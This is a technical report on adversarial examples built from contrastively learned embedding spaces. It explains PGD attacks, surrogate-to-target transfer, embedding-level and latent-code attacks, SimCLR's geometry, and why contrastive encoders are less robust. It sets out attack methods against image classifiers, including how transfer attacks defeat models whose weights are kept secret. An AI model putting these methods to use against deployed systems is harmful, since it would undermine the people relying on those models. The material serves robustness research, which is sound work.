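# Adversarial examples from contrastively learned latent spaces

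## Adversarial examples, latent spaces and three ways to perturb them

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that the model gives a wrong answer where a person would still give the right one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that a standard image classifier labelled correctly and changed the pixels by amounts the eye can hardly detect, after which the classifier labelled them all "ostrich". In tests on handwritten digits, some of the altered images also misled networks that had not been used to make them.

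Most attacks use a classifier's output to decide how to change an image, but an attacker can also use an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called its embedding. The set of possible embeddings is the embedding space, one kind of latent space. Contrastive learning, of which SimCLR is a well-known example, trains an encoder without labels by pulling together the embeddings of two altered copies of one image and pushing apart the embeddings of different images. An attacker who has such an encoder can look for the small change that moves an image's embedding furthest, hoping that the changed image also misleads models the attacker has never seen. The evidence on how well this works, and on whether contrastive training is the reason when it does, comes from experiments that also differ in many other respects.

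### How large a change

For a classifier C, an image x and a change d, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) calls x + d an adversarial example if the size of d is at most ε and C(x + d) differs from C(x). This definition covers untargeted attacks; in a targeted attack, C(x + d) must equal a class the attacker chose beforehand. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure d. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

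A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, often scaled to run from 0 to 1. A common L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each number by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every number by the full amount produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 12 and an L1 norm of about 4,700. With an L2 budget of 12, an attacker could instead turn a patch of about seven by seven pixels from black to white and leave the rest of the image unchanged. With an L1 budget of 4,700, the patch could be about 39 by 39. Results under different norms are therefore hard to compare.

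Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an arithmetic explanation for why such small changes do harm. If part of a network computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker can increase the sum by ε·m·n by changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. For the image above, with ε at 8/255 and every weight of size 0.01, the increase is about 47. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift the sum by about 0.12.

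### Projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. Training lowers a classifier's loss L, which is low when the output fits the true label y. The attacker keeps the network fixed and changes the image to raise L. The gradient of L with respect to the image gives the direction in which L rises for each pixel value, and the method moves every value by the full ε in that direction. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

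A single large step works well only if the gradient stays much the same along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update, which in slightly simplified notation is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The attacker begins with x₀, which is the original image or, more often, the original plus random noise within the budget. At each round the attacker computes the gradient at the current image xₜ, keeps only its sign, multiplies by a step size α and adds the result to the image. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest point inside the budget. Under an L-infinity budget that amounts to clipping each value to within ε of where it started, and a second clip keeps it a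 valid brightness. Say a pixel value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. (The name is a little misleading, since the attacker climbs the loss; "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed.)

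PGD is a local search, so it could get stuck at a poor local maximum. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

L can be any quantity that is differentiable with respect to the pixels, so the procedure also works with the distance between two embeddings in place of a classifier's loss.

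### Attacking a model that nobody can inspect

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires access to the model's weights. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "white-box" for attacks that assume full knowledge of the system, "black-box" for those that assume little or none, and "gray-box" for cases in between. Some black-box attackers can still query the model and use the scores or labels it returns. An attacker who can't send queries can compute adversarial examples on a different model and try them on the one under attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) call the first model the surrogate and the second the target. An example transfers when it is made on the surrogate and also causes an error on the target. Where transfer works reliably, keeping a model's weights secret gives little protection.

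How well adversarial examples transfer between models varies widely. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples computed on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units made a similar network with 100-unit layers err 20.3% of the time. In the other direction the figure was 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors on either network, so the transfer depended on the specific perturbations and not just their size, though the effect was modest. Examples from one heavily regularised linear classifier misled the same two networks 47% and 48% of the time, but they were also more than twice as distorted, and a transfer rate means little without the size of the distortion allowed.

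Papers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of adversarial examples that fool the target, but they calculate it differently. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Other papers count every wrong prediction, or every changed prediction. For example, a target might classify 80 of 100 clean images correctly. If the attack makes it misclassify 32 of those, and switches 12 of the 20 already misclassified images to another wrong label, the success rate is 40% (32/80) by the first method, 52% (52/100) by the second and 44% (44/100) by the third.

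Several studies have tested transfer on images stored as floating-point numbers, which record finer differences than an ordinary image file can. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, recommends saving adversarial images as PNG or JPG files before testing them on a target model.

### On and off the data manifold

Pictures of real things take up very little of the space of possible pictures. Setting every pixel at random produces static. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lie on or near a lower-dimensional set, the data manifold, inside the space of all possible inputs. Stutz and colleagues built a dataset for which this holds by construction. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Every picture has 784 pixels, yet the letter, the font and a few transformation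 parameters determine it completely.

An off-manifold adversarial example is an image that the process behind the data would not produce, such as a letter with faint static across its blank background. An on-manifold example is a plausible image that the classifier gets wrong, such as the same letter at a slightly different angle. Stutz and colleagues also require the original label to remain the most probable one under the true data distribution, because otherwise redrawing a 5 as a 6 could count as a successful attack.

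They then tested which kind an ordinary attack produces. For each adversarial example from a PGD-style attack on the letters, they searched for the nearest point on the manifold and almost always found the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A rougher test on real handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from neighbouring images, gave the same result. On-manifold adversarial examples also exist, but they were significantly harder to find. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors, which more training data reduces.

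### Three operations under one name

Researchers speak of perturbing "in latent space" for three quite different operations.

In an embedding-level attack, the attacker changes the pixels and uses the embedding only to decide how. With an encoder f, the task is to

choose d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε so as to maximise ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖₂.

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, solve this with 20 steps of PGD, a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. They start from a randomly perturbed copy of the image. Some such start is necessary because the distance is at its minimum of zero when d = 0, so the gradient gives no direction to follow. The attack requires the encoder's weights but no labels or classifier, and it produces an ordinary image that anyone can feed to another model.

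Attacking an encoder can severely damage the performance of models built on top of it. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of DINO encoders, which learn by self-distillation, a label-free method that matches two views of an image without negative pairs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 1% for two of the encoders and from 98% to 4% for a third. Each classifier used the attacked encoder, so these results are white-box with respect to the encoder and do not measure transfer to a separately trained network.

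In a targeted form of the idea, Sabour and colleagues altered a source image so that its activations at a chosen layer k came as close as possible to those of a guide image. In the notation of *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), they minimise ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_g)‖₂² over images I within an L-infinity distance δ of the source, where φₖ gives the activations and I_g is the guide. The attacker supplies the guide image instead of the label that other targeted attacks need. Sabour and colleagues also converted the resulting activations back into images, and the reconstructions resembled the guide, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

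A latent-code attack works from the other end. A decoder g is a network that produces an image from a vector, the latent code z. The attacker changes the code and decodes it:

x′ = g(z + d).

Stutz and colleagues used this to make their on-manifold examples. They obtained z by passing the image through an encoder, then searched for the d that most increased the classifier's loss on the decoded image, subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ η. The result is again an image, so it can be tested on any model. But η now limits the change to the code, and a small change there may alter many pixels. An attack of this type can stay within η and still far exceed an L-infinity pixel budget, which makes its success rates hard to compare with those of an embedding-level attack. It also depends on the decoder. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class, which requires labels, and on photographs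 of faces the quality of those models visibly limited the examples.

In a representation-space attack the attacker leaves the image alone and adds a vector to the network's hidden activations while it is running. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, set the two possibilities side by side for a model that computes a representation φ(x) and reads off its answer with weights w. An attack on the input gives w · φ(x + d), and an attack on the representation gives

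w · (φ(x) + d).

The formulas differ only in the position of a bracket, but the second produces no altered image. The attacker must be able to change values inside the model, and could transfer only the vector d to another model. Gupta and colleagues proved that d will generally not do the same damage there unless the two models' representations are aligned.

A contrastive encoder maps images to embeddings but has no decoder to map them back, because its training compares embeddings and never reconstructs images. An embedding-level attack can use the encoder unchanged. A latent-code attack also needs either a decoder trained on the encoder's embeddings or a separate generative model, and any transfer may then be due as much to the added model as to the contrastive space.

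### Why should the damage spread?

An attacker may find a change to an image that moves its embedding far from its original position in one encoder. It is not clear why the same change should affect a classifier that someone else trained, with labels, on a different architecture.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed early on that models trained on the same task learn similar functions, so a perturbation direction that causes errors in one often causes errors in the others. They tested this with adversarial digits generated from a deep network. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a third, much less linear type of model, the figure was only 54.3%.

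In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explained adversarial examples by properties of the data rather than of the models. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. They claim that ordinary image collections contain many features that are both useful and non-robust, and that models trained on similar data come to rely on similar ones. A perturbation that disturbs these features would therefore harm many models at once. This report calls this claim the shared-features hypothesis.

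In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to some other class t, and then labelled it t. To a human, every image in the new set looks mislabelled. Yet new networks trained only on this set reached 63.3% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images when t was random, and 43.7% when a fixed rule derived t from the true class. Guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that helps to classify normal images. To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set. The architectures that learned more from it were also, when trained normally, fooled more often by the original model's adversarial examples. This correlation rests on only five points, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not exploit non-robust features.

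If the hypothesis is right, a contrastive encoder could be a good surrogate. It learns from the images alone, without being tied to one set of labels, so disturbing its embedding ought to disturb features that many other models use. But similar data may not be enough. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of small networks that had to represent more features than they had dimensions, so the features overlapped and changing one also changed others. Both networks in a pair learned the same task from the same kind of data, but started from different random weights. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%, and a correlation pattern across all the classes, which forced almost the same arrangement every time, raised it to 98%. These are toy networks, but they suggest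 that transfer depends on models arranging their features similarly, and that the data only sometimes determine that arrangement.

Larger image classifiers show something similar. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the image regions where different classifiers are sensitive to attack and finds near-zero similarity among ordinary classifiers. The similarity is consistently positive among classifiers hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), and attacks transfer better within that group. Awad and colleagues attacked a fixed set of hardened targets with a budget of 16/255. The targets' average accuracy was 48% when the attacks came from ordinary surrogates and 13% when they came from hardened ones. Among deepfake detectors, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that a shared network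 backbone matters more to transfer for one attack, and shared pretraining and data matter more for another, so it may not be possible to rank surrogates without specifying the attack.

The strongest evidence against using a contrastive surrogate comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They extracted non-robust features from a supervised CIFAR-10 model, trained SimCLR on images containing only those features, and tested the resulting embeddings with a linear classifier. The classifier reached 43% of SimCLR's accuracy on the raw images, compared with 79% for robust features. Much of what supervised models use in non-robust features is therefore of little use to a contrastive learner. Consistent with this, adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive models, even when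 both used the same architecture. Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to a particular way of training.

This doesn't quite settle the matter for embedding-level attacks. In the transfer test, Li and colleagues put a linear classifier on each encoder and attacked its labelled output, so they did not measure what happens when an attacker moves the embedding as far as possible. They came closer in a second experiment, where they attacked the contrastive loss directly with a budget of 4/255, and the supervised loss changed rather little. A larger budget, a different encoder or smoother perturbations might change that, but we would then want to know how much of the transfer that factor accounts for.

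## How a contrastive loss arranges images in the embedding space

Knowing where training puts the embeddings, and what happens to them when the loss rises, helps us judge whether an attack on a contrastive encoder could transfer better than the one Li and colleagues tried. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which was built largely from existing components.

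### SimCLR step by step

Training starts from a batch of N unlabelled images. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each by cropping out part of the image and resizing it to full size, sometimes flipping it, then distorting the colours and blurring the result. Researchers call these alterations augmentations. The two copies of one image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form negative pairs. The colour distortion matters because two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone are enough to tell photographs apart. Without the distortion, a network could match copies by their colours and learn little about what the pictures show.

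The encoder f, by default a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), turns each copy into an embedding h of 2,048 numbers. A small second network, the projection head, reduces h to 128 numbers. SimCLR divides the result by its length, so the final vector u lies on the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1. The similarity of two copies is the dot product of their final vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways.

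For a copy i whose partner is j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(uᵢ·uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·uₖ / τ) ].

The sum runs over every copy in the batch except i, so it includes the partner and 2(N − 1) negatives. The largest batch Chen and colleagues used, 8,192 images, gives 16,382 negatives. The fraction is a softmax, the formula classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities, and can be read as the probability of picking the right partner out of the batch. SimCLR averages the loss over all positive pairs, in both orders, and updates the encoder and the head together to lower it.

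The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. Each negative repels the copy with a force proportional to exp(uᵢ·uₖ / τ). At τ = 0.5, a negative with similarity 0.1 repels 1.8 times as strongly as one with similarity −0.2. At τ = 0.1 the ratio is 20, so nearly all the repulsion comes from the images that already lie closest. Chen and colleagues tested several temperatures by training a linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 59.7% at τ = 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1 and 58.0% at 1. The encoder trained at 0.05 was the best of these at matching copies, so better performance on the training task does not necessarily mean more useful embeddings.

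After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and use its input, h. A linear classifier does more than 10 percentage points better on h than on the head's output. They suspected that the head learns to remove whatever the augmentations change, which may include colours or orientations that a later task needs. To test this, they added rotation, noise and an edge filter to the augmentations, then trained small networks to detect which alteration an image had undergone. A network given h identified the angle of rotation 67.6% of the time, compared with 25.6% for one given the head's output and 25% for guessing.

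The distinction between the two layers also matters for attacks. The loss acts on u, but an attacker who has the encoder without its head can access only h, and the attack that Kowalczuk and colleagues used moves an encoder's output directly. Theorems about the sphere apply directly to u but only indirectly to h.

### Every image its own class

SimCLR's task is a form of instance discrimination. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) based this task on an observation about ordinary classifiers. A classifier shown a leopard also gives high scores to "jaguar" and "cheetah", and a much lower one to "bookcase", although its training labels don't indicate which classes resemble each other. Wu and colleagues asked whether resemblance would also emerge among single images if every image were its own class, which on ImageNet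 means 1.2 million classes instead of 1,000.

An ordinary classifier learns a weight vector for each class. Wu and colleagues replaced these vectors with a stored embedding of each training image, so the network learns by comparing images with each other and can compare new images in the same way. When they labelled CIFAR-10 test images by their nearest neighbours in the embedding space, 80.8% of the labels were correct, against 63.0% when they trained the network with a separate weight vector for each image. SimCLR stores no embeddings and instead compares each augmented copy of an image with the other copies in the batch.

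Two photographs of dogs are a negative pair under this scheme, and the loss pushes them apart like any other negative pair. Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues call such pairs false negatives in *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (2020). In a batch of 4,096 ImageNet images, each copy has about eight false negatives on average, if the 1,000 classes are equally common. Dropping two suspected false negatives per copy, out of 8,190 negatives, raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Embeddings of one class still tend to gather in the same region, though nothing in the loss requires this, presumably because similar images are hard for the network to separate and heavily cropped photographs of different dogs can look much alike.

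### What an attacker does by raising the loss

Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and a copy has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1, 0 and −0.2 to three negatives. Dividing these similarities by the temperature and exponentiating gives 6.05 for the partner and 1.22, 1.00 and 0.67 for the negatives, for a total of 8.94. The partner's share of the total is 0.68, so the loss is −log 0.68, or about 0.39.

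An attacker now changes the pixels of the copy until its similarity to the partner is only 0.1. The angle between the two has grown from 26 to 84 degrees. If the other similarities stay as they were, the partner's share drops to 0.30 and the loss rises to about 1.21. The partner is now no closer than the nearest negative, and a network that had to pick it out of the batch would do little better than chance. (In a real attack the other similarities would change as well, since the copy has moved relative to everything else on the sphere.)

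According to the gradient formula that Chen and colleagues derive, an attacker who climbs the loss pushes u away from its partner with a weight of (1 − P)/τ, where P is the partner's share, and pulls it towards each negative with a weight of that negative's share divided by τ. In the example, these weights grow as the attack proceeds, at least over the range shown here. The push starts at 0.65 and the pulls at 0.27, 0.22 and 0.15. Once the similarity to the partner has fallen to 0.1, the push is 1.41 and the pulls are 0.59, 0.49 and 0.33.

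Raising the contrastive loss resembles the embedding-level attack that only maximises a distance. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the similarity, so lowering the similarity to the partner increases the distance from it. The negatives add a preferred direction, towards the other images in the batch that are already most similar. Neither attack guarantees a wrong label, because the nearest negative to a dog may be another dog, and a classifier built on h may depend on directions that hardly affect u. These are inferences from the form of the loss, and they suggest that an attack could raise the contrastive loss a good deal without fooling even a classifier on the same encoder.

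### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the loss does to all embeddings at once. The logarithm of a fraction splits into a difference, so the loss in the example is also −0.9/0.5 + log 8.94 = −1.80 + 2.19 = 0.39. The first part involves only the positive pair. The second part contains the negatives and grows roughly as log M, where M is their number, because the sum has more and more terms. Wang and Isola subtract log M and prove that, for a fixed temperature, as M grows without limit,

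loss − log M → −(1/τ) · E[ u(x)·u(y) ] + E[ log E[ exp(u(x)·u(x⁻) / τ) ] ].

Here x and y are a positive pair, x⁻ is an independently drawn image, and E is an average (in the second term, first over x⁻ and then over x). The first term, alignment, is smallest exactly when both images in every positive pair have the same embedding. Encoders that spread the data perfectly evenly over the sphere minimise the second term, uniformity, if such encoders exist. The gap between the loss at a finite M and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M, so using four times as many negatives halves the bound on the gap.

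Spreading images evenly requires more than keeping them far apart on average. If half of all images sat at one pole of the sphere and half at the opposite pole, the average similarity would be zero, as it is for an even spread. But the exponential in the uniformity term gives close pairs far more weight than distant ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the term is 1.33 for the two poles and about 0.02 for an even spread over a sphere in 128 dimensions.

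With a finite dataset, no encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity, so training produces a compromise between them. Perfect alignment would map every augmented copy of an image to the same point. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so their embeddings would occupy at most 50,000 points, however many copies were made, and a finite set of points cannot be spread evenly over a continuous surface. Wang and Isola also point out that perfect uniformity may be impossible if the data manifold has fewer dimensions than the sphere.

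Wang and Isola illustrated alignment and uniformity with a small experiment. They took three copies of a network based on AlexNet, an older convolutional design, and limited the output to two numbers, so that every CIFAR-10 image mapped to a point on a circle. One network kept its random starting weights, another learned from labels, and a third learned contrastively with a temperature of 0.5 and 256 negatives. The contrastive network spread validation images most evenly around the circle and also kept positive pairs close together. A circle has little room for ten classes, and the comparison relies mainly on plots, but Wang and Isola also trained encoders on separate measures of alignment and uniformity, without any contrastive loss. These encoders did as well as or better than contrastively trained ones on later tasks. However, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised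 Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that this even spread makes encoders less robust.

The theorem describes the best possible function of any kind. A particular network, trained for a limited time on limited batches, may not get close to it.

### Recovering the variables behind an image

Alignment and uniformity don't determine where each image is embedded. Shuffling the embeddings of unrelated images around an evenly filled sphere would leave both terms unchanged. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) obtained a much stronger result by making assumptions about how images and positive pairs are generated.

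They suppose that a few latent variables z, such as the position and colour of an object, determine each image through a fixed process g, so that x = g(z), and that two different settings of z never give the same image. The vector z lies on a unit sphere, where all points are equally likely. The second image of a positive pair has its own latent variables z̃, which fall near z with a probability density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a sort of bell curve on a sphere, and a larger κ makes it narrower. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently flexible encoder that minimises the loss with infinitely many negatives satisfies, apart from a constant scale,

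u(g(z)) = A z,

where A is an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof has three steps. First, in the limit, the loss measures the mismatch between the true distribution of partners and the distribution that the encoder's similarities imply. Second, this mismatch is smallest when the two distributions are equal. Both have the same exponential form, so the dot products of embeddings must then be proportional to those of the latent variables. Third, a map that preserves all dot products on a sphere can only rotate or reflect it. The shuffling above is impossible here because overlapping positive pairs tie each image to its neighbours.

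The latent variables are therefore "recovered" only in a limited sense. No single coordinate of the embedding need stand for position or colour, but a linear formula can compute each of them from the embedding, and distances between embeddings match distances between latent variables. This suggests that if real encoders behaved like this, an attacker who moved an embedding by a given amount would change the apparent content of the scene by a corresponding amount. However, the theorem covers only images that g can produce, so it does not constrain the embedding of a photograph with adversarial noise added, which g would normally not produce.

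Zimmermann and colleagues first tested the theory with ten latent variables and a random neural network as g. A linear regression from the embeddings explained 99.4% of the variance in the true variables, and at least 98% when the distributions violated the theory's assumptions. They then rendered 250,000 images of an object under a spotlight, controlled by ten variables that fill a box. When they formed positive pairs from nearby values of those variables, the regression explained 96.7% of the variance with a box-shaped embedding space and 65.7% with the usual sphere. When they made the pairs with SimCLR's augmentations, it explained 45.5%.

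Random crops and colour changes are a poor substitute for small random changes in every latent variable. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues prove in *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) that recovering the latent variables requires positive pairs that can differ in every variable. If some variables stay fixed within each pair, an encoder can lower the loss by slightly shrinking the directions that do vary, because this brings positive pairs closer together while barely reducing uniformity. A distorted map then has a lower loss than any faithful one. In simulations with three-dimensional latent vectors, fixing one coordinate within pairs cut the explained variance from at least 99% to between 5% and 25% for four of the five generating processes, and to 72% for the fifth. Encoders built to mirror the generating process still recovered the variables well, which suggests that the architecture determines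 much of the geometry that people attribute to the loss.

### Do the embeddings form a latent manifold?

The embeddings of natural images are at best an incomplete copy of the data manifold, even if they are treated as a latent manifold that an attacker could move along or that an attacked image would leave. To the extent that positive pairs share an embedding, u cannot contain information about what the augmentations change. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) measured this in *InfoNCE*, a paper named after the family of losses that includes SimCLR's, by training linear classifiers to detect changes of brightness, contrast, hue and the like. On CIFAR-10 the classifiers were right 51.8% of the time from the output of the projection head and 57.7% of the time from h, where guessing gives 50%. On ImageNet the figures were 53.0% and 74.4%.

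Keeping more of this information did not improve classification. Rusak and colleagues modified the loss to allow for variables that change by different amounts. On CIFAR-10, this raised the detection rate based on h to 80.5% but lowered accuracy on the ten classes from 90.9% to 88.4%. Two photographs that differ only in hue are thus different points on the data manifold but may be nearly the same point on the sphere. An attacker guided by u would get little signal from such changes, even though another classifier might be sensitive to them.

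The idea of leaving the manifold has a different problem. If natural images were spread perfectly evenly over the sphere, no embedding could count as unusual because of its position, so even an image with obviously unnatural noise would have an ordinary embedding. This follows from the definition of uniformity, although none of these papers draws the conclusion for attacks. The sphere would still be sparsely populated. By a rough calculation, if 1.2 million embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions, a random point would typically have a similarity of only about 0.4 to its nearest neighbour among them. A new, unaltered photograph could be that far from the training images too, so distance alone wouldn't expose an attack.

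In practice, embeddings do not fill the sphere. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that the 128-dimensional embeddings of validation images had almost no variation in some directions. They traced this to two causes, which they analysed in simplified linear networks. Training shrinks the weights in directions where the augmentations create more variation than the images themselves contain. Networks with several layers also tend towards solutions that use few dimensions, even when the augmentations are weak. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports the same kind of collapse for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

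Some theory suggests instead that embeddings spread evenly in all directions. According to *Shared Gaussianization* (2026), Betser and colleagues showed that projections of contrastive embeddings onto a few dimensions become Gaussian (bell-shaped) as the number of embedding dimensions grows, given certain assumptions about alignment and concentration. An evenly filled sphere has this property, but so does an evenly filled slice of the sphere that still has many dimensions, so the result doesn't rule out collapse. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) proves that a Gaussian version of the uniformity term favours equal variance in all directions. The unused directions must then come from alignment under strong augmentation and from the way networks train.

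In Jing and colleagues' linear analysis, the collapse is in the weights. A matrix that sends natural images into a subspace sends every other input there too, so no change to the pixels could move an embedding into the unused directions. A nonlinear network may behave differently, since weights that ignore a direction for natural images could respond to unnatural ones, but these papers did not test that. There is even less reason to expect attacks to exploit unused directions in h. Jing and colleagues found that training with a projection head prevents the collapse in the layer before it, and *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) likewise places the collapse after the head. An attacker who works on h therefore has more directions available, and only measurements on attacked images can show which of them lead away from the natural ones.

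## Why contrastively trained encoders are easier to disturb

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues found that classifiers built on contrastive encoders fail under smaller perturbations than classifiers trained with labels. They attribute this weakness to the even spread of contrastive embeddings. Later measurements support the finding for SimCLR, but not for every contrastive method, and cast doubt on part of the explanation.

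### From false negatives to neighbouring classes

Gupta and colleagues argue that contrastively trained encoders are easier to disturb because of false negatives, which are images of the same class that the loss pushes apart. Pushing them apart spreads individual images evenly over the sphere, whereas training with labels would spread only the classes. Without labels, each class therefore covers a wide region that borders on others, and a small shift can carry an embedding across a border.

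Only the link between the loss and the even spread has been proved, through Wang and Isola's limit theorem, which does not single out false negatives. If classes are equally common, false negatives make up about 10% of all negatives on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. They probably have a disproportionately large effect, because the loss repels the closest images hardest and images of the same class tend to lie close together.

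Gupta and colleagues compare surface areas to show that an even spread brings classes closer together. If C classes share a sphere of area A equally, each covers A/C. They assume that the distance from the centre of a class to its border is proportional to this area. With labels, training can pull the images of a class closer together, so the ratio of between-class to within-class distance can grow without limit. Without labels, each of the N training images occupies an area of at least A/N, so the ratio cannot exceed N/C. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, this limit is 5,000.

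This argument is a heuristic because it treats areas as distances. On a sphere in 128 dimensions, a round cap that covers a tenth of the surface has a radius of about 83 degrees, and one that covers 1/50,000 of the surface has a radius of about 69 degrees. An area ratio of 5,000 therefore corresponds to a distance ratio of only about 1.2. When Gupta and colleagues measured average distances between CIFAR-10 images, the ratio was 1.19 for a self-supervised contrastive encoder and 1.98 for one trained with a contrastive loss that uses labels. The match between 1.19 and 1.2 is probably a coincidence, since the measured ratio averages over all pairs of images. The difference between the encoders is in the predicted direction, but the area formula doesn't predict its size.

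The last step, from neighbouring classes to easy errors, rests on the intuition that networks are fairly smooth, so moving an embedding across a distant border should require a larger change to the pixels. This assumes that the two encoders respond about equally strongly to the pixels. Even if they do, the distance ratio can't determine robustness by itself. If we stretch all the embeddings along one direction and adjust the linear classifier to undo the stretch, the ratio changes, but the classifier still gives the same answer for every image and so is exactly as robust as before.

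### The controlled comparison on CIFAR

To isolate the effect of the training method, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in three ways on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Some networks learned with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, some with a supervised contrastive loss, which treats all images of a class as positive pairs, and some without labels, as in SimCLR. Every network trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, with the same augmentations, except that colour distortion was weaker for the cross-entropy networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

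| Dataset and training | Clean | Fast gradient sign, 8/255 | PGD, L2 budget 0.25 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.4 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 38.8 | 18.4 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10, self-supervised contrastive | 92.7 | 26.8 | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 74.9 | 14.3 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | 76.3 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
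| CIFAR-100, self-supervised contrastive | 68.9 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 8.7 |

AutoAttack combines four attacks, including versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and one attack that relies only on querying the model. Gupta and colleagues tried six attack settings on each dataset, and the self-supervised networks did worst in all of them.

On CIFAR-10, the supervised contrastive networks were the most robust, so the contrastive form of the loss does not reduce robustness there. But on CIFAR-100, they were less robust than the cross-entropy networks in five of the six settings, all except an attack with an L1 budget. The CIFAR-100 result casts some doubt on the idea that tighter classes make a classifier more robust.

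Labels also improved robustness in a separate study on the same two datasets. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) attacked networks with 20 steps of PGD and found that those trained contrastively without labels were the least robust. Adding a supervised loss to the contrastive loss made them more robust, even though the contrastive loss still pushed false negatives apart.

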